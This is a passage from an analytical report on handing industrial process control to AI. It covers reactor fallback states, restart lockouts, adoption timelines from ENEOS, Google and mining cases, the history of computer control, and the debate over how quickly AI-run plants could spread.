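| Offshore platform | Valves and pumps shut down in order | Oil and gas remain under pressure |
| Distillation column | Steam off, cooling on | Hot liquid and vapour remain inside |
| Reactor that gives off heat | Feed off, cooling on, perhaps a chemical to stop the reaction | The reaction continues and heats itself |

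One driverless truck that lost its grip on an overwatered ramp at 47 km/h still came to rest within nine seconds. A reactor can get more dangerous after the AI has stopped. Suppose it holds 10 tonnes of liquid, each kilogram of which needs 2 kilojoules to warm by one degree, and the reaction gives off 1,000 kilojoules a second. If the cooling fails, the temperature rises by

1,000 / (10,000 × 2) = 0.05°C a second

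or 3°C a minute. Many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10°C. At that rate, this one would be giving off twice as much heat in less than two and a half minutes, even with the feed shut off, as long as enough unreacted material remained.

The owner of such a plant has to find a fallback state in which the process can safely wait, because "stop" isn't an option. A distillation column can often run at total reflux, with the feed and product lines closed and all the condensed liquid returning to the column, though it still needs steam, cooling water and working pressure control. Before approving closed-loop control, a reviewer should ask how long the plant can stay in its waiting state, which equipment that state depends on, and whether conventional control can reach it from every point in the AI's operating envelope. If it can't, the envelope is too wide.

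Restarting needs its own rule, as the 2019 incident with the two trucks showed. If an AI has stopped a pump and a technician goes to open the casing, the pump must not restart just because the data connection has recovered. Plants already lock equipment off before people work on it. An AI that controls pumps should not be able to bypass that lock, and a person on site should decide when to remove it.

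## How long the transition takes

ENEOS Materials adopted its AI controller 31 months after the project began. Almost three years later, the company was still looking for a second place to use one. Forecasts often confuse the time a first adoption takes with the time it takes to extend the technology to other uses.

A first unit has a project team, a start date and usually an announcement when the AI takes control. Extending AI control to a company's other units depends on how similar the units are and how many engineers the company can spare. Adoption across a sector also depends on competitors, suppliers and the law, and has no clear end because some plants never adopt AI control.

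### Dates from the published cases

| Case | Project start | Advice to operators | First direct control | Formal adoption | Wider use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials column | August 2020 | 3 or 6 months | January 2022 | March 2023 | None announced |
| ENEOS refinery, Kawasaki | Unknown | Unknown | Two-day run by early 2022 | January 2023 (continuous use) | Crude unit, January 2024 |
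| Google data centres | Unknown | 2016 | By August 2018 | Unknown | "Multiple" sites by August 2018 |
| Two commercial buildings | Unknown | None reported | Three-month trial, date unknown | None reported | None reported |
| Fadhili gas plant | Unknown | Unknown | By October 2025 | Unknown | None announced |
| Ruwais petrochemicals | June 2025 | Trials in 2025 | Not confirmed | Not yet | Under consideration |
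| Rio Tinto trains | February 2012 | Does not apply | Trials from 2014 | May 2018 | Project complete, December 2018 |
| BHP trucks, Jimblebar | Unknown | Does not apply | 2014 | Unknown | Whole mine by about 2017 |
| Ivar Aasen platform | 2013 (approved plan) | Does not apply | Does not apply | January 2019 (control from shore) | Yggdrasil, planned for 2027 |

Only the first six rows are about trained models, because the trains and trucks run mostly on rules that engineers wrote, and people still make the decisions at Ivar Aasen. Of those six, only ENEOS Materials has a date or duration for every step up to adoption. The company took 17 months to reach direct control. Google took about two years just to get from advice to direct control, although it was covering several sites by then.

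These dates probably make the change look faster than it usually is. Companies rarely announce failed projects, and a project stuck in advisory mode has no date for direct control. Histories of the first control computers also mostly record the installations that worked, although Smith (1970), looking back on their first ten years in *Digital Control of Industrial Processes*, recalled "a few outright failures". Some start dates are also missing. Yokogawa announced when its agents at Fadhili were in control but not when the work began, so outsiders can't tell whether it took one year or five.

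### Where the time goes

The controller ran in advisory mode for three to six of the 17 months before the closed-loop test at ENEOS Materials, which leaves 11 to 14 months for the simulator, the training and the engineering review. The test lasted 35 days. The column then ran for about 13 more months, with a planned shutdown near the beginning, before the company formally adopted the controller.

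Modelling a plant was slow long before AI. A supervisory computer adjusts the setpoints of ordinary controllers. Smith reported that building the model for one typically took several engineers a year or more, plus plant tests and laboratory work, and could easily account for a quarter of the project's cost. Some companies installed the computer early to help with the modelling. A plant could do something similar today by running an AI in shadow mode while engineers are still correcting the simulator.

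Much of the other work can happen at the same time. While the engineers build the simulator, the safety team can start the hazard analysis, the lawyers can settle the contract, and the operators can learn how the AI will behave. The final change review, however, has to wait for the version of the model that the plant will run. Advisory use has to come before closed loop because it is meant to catch faults before the AI takes control. Operators can learn something about the AI's summer behaviour from its advice in summer, but only closed-loop running shows whether its errors build up in hot weather, and adding staff can't shorten the wait for summer.

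If the AI needs a new valve or sensor that technicians can't fit while the plant is running, the project may have to wait for a planned shutdown. If a plant stops for major maintenance every four years and the order for the valve is a month late, the project may have to wait another four years or pay for a special stop. An AI that uses existing instruments avoids this delay.

An AI inside a safety function may have to wait for a certificate and a new law, neither of which an optimiser outside the safety instrumented system (SIS) usually needs. The specification for neural networks is still a draft, and the general standard, IEC 61508, has had only two editions since 1998.

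Even the coming third edition of IEC 61508 will leave many questions open. *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), by the Finnish consultancy Gofore, gives 2027 as the expected date for the edition's main parts to become official. It says the edition makes some provision for algorithms whose output can vary but gives little detail, and that nobody has settled how much statistical testing such algorithms need. An owner who waits for an agreed answer could wait longer than a first-unit project takes.

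### Estimates for a first and a tenth unit

The table gives rough estimates, in months, for supervised autonomy on a unit like the butadiene column, with the AI outside the SIS. The ENEOS figures follow from the company's dates, and the rest are judgements based on the cases. The low estimates assume good data, no new equipment and a well-timed start. The high estimates assume that the engineers have to retrain the model and then wait six months for a shutdown.

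| Part | ENEOS Materials | First unit, low | First unit, high | Tenth similar unit, low | Tenth similar unit, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, training and engineering review | 11–14 | 6 | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| Advisory mode | 3–6 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Extra delay from change review, staff training and contract | None reported | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Wait for a shutdown | None reported | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
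| Closed-loop test | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Supervised running before adoption | 13 | 6 | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| **Total** | **31** | **16** | **54** | **7** | **30** |

On these figures, the AI on a first unit takes control after 9 to 39 months, and formal adoption comes after 16 to 54 months. Six months of supervised running is enough only if it includes both the coldest and the hottest weather. For the tenth unit, three months could be enough if they cover the hardest season and earlier units have already run through the others.

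The estimates for the tenth unit are much weaker, because no process company has published dates for ten units under AI control. ENEOS Corporation's crude unit followed its butadiene unit by a year, but work on the crude unit had started well before the butadiene unit was in continuous use. BHP planned to convert 41 trucks at South Flank in 15 months, or one every 11 days, but haul trucks are far more alike than distillation columns, and they share the same roads.

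Older control software suggests a slower pace. *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) reports that Shell first used its own predictive controller in 1973. By about 1980 its engineers had finished four such controllers on catalytic crackers, the units that break heavy oil into petrol, and were working on two more.

If a company has enough engineers for three AI projects at a time, and every unit after the first goes as fast as the tenth, nine more units take three rounds, or 21 to 90 months. The whole programme then takes 3 to 12 years. A real company would probably be slower, since its second unit can't benefit from the experience of eight others.

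The same engineers also have to keep the finished controllers working. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015) cites a Japanese survey in which 33% of predictive controller users called dealing with worsening performance a major problem. McKinsey's *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* reports that some companies have fewer than 10% of their installed advanced controls switched on or optimised. Those are presumably the worst cases, since Shell's average was 86%, but managers whose existing controllers are neglected have little reason to pay for more.

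A permanent central team can help by bringing what it learned on the first project to later ones. International Paper was one of the first companies to have a computer control a change of paper grade, at its Georgetown mill. A member of its process control group recalls in the Computer History Museum's *We’ve Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011) that the group later moved to Mobile, Alabama, where much of the corporate staff worked, and helped many other mills install computers.

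Smith thought repeat orders might be the best sign that companies had accepted supervisory computers. They are a good test for AI as well, because a buyer placing a second order has seen the first system's faults. ENEOS Corporation has passed this test once, by adopting AI for the crude unit after the butadiene unit. ENEOS Materials had not passed it by the end of 2025.

### How earlier control technologies spread

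Texaco began working with the engineering firm Ramo-Wooldridge in 1956 to put a computer in charge of a unit at its Port Arthur refinery in Texas. *Control and the Digital Computer* (Bennett, 2002) reports that the computer went on line in March 1959. It read 103 measurements and had 14 outputs, five of which moved the reactor's feed valves directly, while the other nine adjusted the setpoints of conventional controllers. The project took between 26 and 38 months to reach direct control, compared with 17 months at ENEOS Materials. If these two projects are typical, the time needed has roughly halved over six decades as computers have improved.

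Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) went further at its soda ash plant in Fleetwood, where work began in 1959 and a computer took over 98 control loops in November 1962. Engineers at Monsanto heard about the project in 1961 and hurried to try the idea on a unit in Texas. They had a computer running it by March 1962, eight months before ICI. But Monsanto's trial lasted three months, while ICI's system ran for three years, so competition can speed up a first demonstration without bringing lasting use much sooner.

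By 1965, six years after Port Arthur, industry was using more than 1,000 digital computers for control. The transition was slower than that number suggests, because many of them only recorded data or adjusted setpoints, and plants often kept conventional controllers as a backup. Smith describes a users' workshop that wanted computers with direct control to be available 99.95% of the time, which allows about four hours of downtime a year. The backup was often a complete second control system, so the computer saved nothing on equipment. Similarly, an AI will save nothing on staff if the owner has to keep the operators as a fallback.

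Texaco's own refineries show how long the rest can take. According to *Delayed coking unit*, a conference paper on the company's Los Angeles refinery, a project to replace pneumatic and separate electronic instruments with distributed digital control began there in 1982, which was 23 years after Port Arthur. The refinery started with the unit it controlled worst, much as ENEOS Materials later chose a column that conventional control couldn't handle.

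Advanced process control (APC) spread over a similar period. Suppliers told Qin and Badgwell that there were more than 4,600 applications of predictive control by 1999, 26 years after Shell's first. The number had roughly doubled since 1995. Refining accounted for 67% of the applications that suppliers classified by industry. The count is loose because each supplier decided what an application was. One might be a controller for a whole chemical plant, and another an engine controller that had sold thousands of copies. The count also leaves out most systems that companies developed in-house. It doesn't give a rate of adoption, because nobody divided the total by the number of units that could have used predictive control.

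Some of that delay came from technical obstacles rather than from waiting for permission. In the early 1960s, engineers tried to have computers find the best path for a process as it changed, but they lacked accurate models, and the controllers they designed were too complex for the computers of the day. Theodore Williams of Monsanto predicted in 1964 that the chemical industry would not achieve this before 1972, and his guess was good. An AI that removes technical obstacles could therefore spread faster than APC did.

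People were also an obstacle. An earlier method of optimal control succeeded quickly in aerospace but had little effect on process plants. Qin and Badgwell list several technical reasons, such as its poor handling of limits, then suggest that the culture of process control may have mattered most. Technicians and control engineers had either never come across the method or thought it impractical.

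Safety systems changed more slowly still. IEC 61508, which set common rules for programmable safety systems, was first published 36 years after ICI's computer took over at Fleetwood, though plants were already using such systems by then. In 2011, more than half a century after Port Arthur, Oconee in South Carolina became the first US nuclear plant to replace a reactor's protection system with a fully digital one.

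These histories allow a rough forecast for AI if we count from the 2022 run at Yokkaichi. According to Control Global, Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials calls that run the first reported case of AI directly controlling a chemical plant's outputs. There would be 1,000 installations by 2028 if AI spread as fast as the 1960s computers, or several thousand by 2048, mostly in refineries, if it spread as fast as predictive control. Supervised AI optimisers might then become ordinary in refining and petrochemicals between the early 2030s and the late 2040s. The early date is plausible because most refineries already have the computers and connections that Texaco had to build. Unattended operation and AI safety functions would come later.

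Other plants have more to do first, because an AI can't learn from records that exist only on paper. Sundeep Ravande, who sells software to such plants, told Chemical Processing that many of his customers still rely on paper, binders and walkie-talkies, and that their plant and office computers are not connected.

### The dispute over what sets the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit that transformation more than the technology will. Their example is medicine, where AI may find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the use of AI in safety-critical work lags decades behind its invention.

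Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought expect much faster change, which they call an industrial explosion. In their scenario, AI first directs human workers and later runs factories in which robots build more robots. The first stage is close to advisory mode on a huge scale, and could raise output without anyone giving an AI direct control of plant equipment.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast an economy could grow in the later stage if it could manufacture its own workers. Using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, he calculates that physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. The calculation assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, and Binder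 says current systems are not close to it.

He thinks the few years a technology takes to spread hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also thinks regulation would slow the build-out but not stop it, because the factories would move to whichever state or country allowed them. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, which introduces an interview with Binder, says the estimate of roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation.

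Binder could therefore accept that a first unit takes 16 to 54 months. In his model of the build-out, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time, so many first approvals could happen while the early factories were still being built. His disagreement with Kapoor and colleagues is over whether approval delays the expansion once or slows every round of it.

Suppose output can double every year and approval takes two years. If approval is needed only once, output doubles eight times in the first ten years and ends up 256 times higher. If every new generation of plants has to prove itself for two years before anyone may copy it, each doubling takes three years, and output after ten years is only about ten times higher. Neither extreme is likely. Identical plants can share much of their evidence, but an economy growing that fast would keep changing its designs.

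Binder also expects short delays because he thinks AGI would spread more like a supply of skilled workers than like cars or trains. A plant doesn't redo its hazard analysis when it hires an operator. If an AI could read the manuals, pass the operators' simulator tests and work at an ordinary console, an owner might not need a separate simulator and reward function for each column. However, the law would still treat the AI as a change of technology, and every copy would share the same weaknesses, unlike the people on a new shift.

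*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) weighed nine objections to very fast growth, including regulation, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive, but it leaves open how strongly governments will regulate AI. Government regulation is only part of the question for process plants, because the owner gives most of the permissions. An owner's caution depends on what there is to gain. ENEOS Materials stood to save steam on part of one column, which was too small a gain to justify much risk of a serious accident. If AI could double a plant's output, the owner would accept more risk and pay for a faster review.

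The record of earlier control technologies supports Kapoor and colleagues on existing plants, at least for the next decade or two. It is a poorer guide to Binder's scenario, in which most plants would be new. Kapoor and colleagues call bottlenecks such as slow testing the starting point for analysis, and ask how drug testing could become faster. A plant owner can ask the same about each row of the estimates.

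### What could make it faster

AI that does engineering work would save the most time on the simulator, the training and the review. If it had cut those at ENEOS Materials from 11–14 months to one month, the project would have taken 18 to 21 months instead of 31. Binder notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, so a saving this large is plausible. Someone would still have to check the simulator against the plant, and most of the remaining time would be spent watching the AI control a real column.

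An owner can shorten that last part by giving permission for one season at a time. An AI that has proved itself in winter could run the column in cold weather and hand over to the fallback when the weather gets warmer than any it has handled in closed loop. It would start saving steam months before it had permission for the whole year. The operators would need to know exactly when the handover happens and to practise it.

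Agreeing in advance on the tests for new model versions can shorten reviews after the first approval. If a plant retrains its AI twice a year and each review takes two months, it spends a third of the year reviewing. With the tests already agreed, each review might take two weeks. This works for a model retrained on another year's data, but an update that lets the AI control an additional valve needs a full review.

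Shared evidence would mostly help later units. A company with several similar columns can collect its own evidence, but competitors may not want to show one another their process upsets. A supplier could pool its customers' records if its contracts allowed it. The records would be useful only if they included the sites where owners switched the AI off, which a supplier has little reason to publicise.

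New plants have an advantage because their owners can plan for autonomy before ordering equipment. Aker BP planned from the start to control Ivar Aasen from land, so it didn't have to redesign a working platform. Much of the AI's review can happen during construction, and nobody has to wait for a shutdown to fit a sensor. But a new plant has no past data for training the AI or checking the simulator, and no operators who know how the plant behaves under manual control. In an economy that doubled every year, about half of all plants would be less than a year old, and few of those would have been through both a summer and a winter.

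Political pressure works best where a regulator controls the timetable. The US nuclear regulator took about seven years to produce its new rules for advanced reactors, and a determined government could shorten that process. It could do much less to speed up AI control of an ordinary distillation column, where no regulator is causing the delay. Rivalry between countries, which Binder relies on, would also affect new plants more than old ones, because an owner can build the next refinery in another country but can't move an existing one.

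### What could make it slower

Automation continued at Jimblebar after the truck collisions and at Rio Tinto after the train derailments, but nobody died in those accidents. A toxic release that killed people outside the plant would probably bring a much stronger reaction, particularly if investigators found that an AI had caused it and nobody could explain why.

If owners responded by putting their AI controllers back into advisory mode and replacing the models, each first unit would have to repeat the advisory period, the closed-loop test and the supervised running, which together take 10 to 27 months by the estimates above. New legal requirements could add years, since certifiers would need standards to assess against. Companies that were about to start might wait.

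A cyberattack could have a similar effect without hurting anyone. If attackers used a supplier's update service to change setpoints at one refinery, every customer of that supplier would have to assume its own plant was exposed. Owners would cut the connection, move the model onto a computer inside the plant and check which version had been running. Plants that already ran the model on site, with no permanent link to the supplier, could return to closed-loop control within weeks.

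The risk grows as plants standardise. If ten columns run the same software, evidence from one can help the others get approved sooner, but a fault in that software can also take all ten out of service on the same day. The company would then need enough practised operators to run them all by hand.
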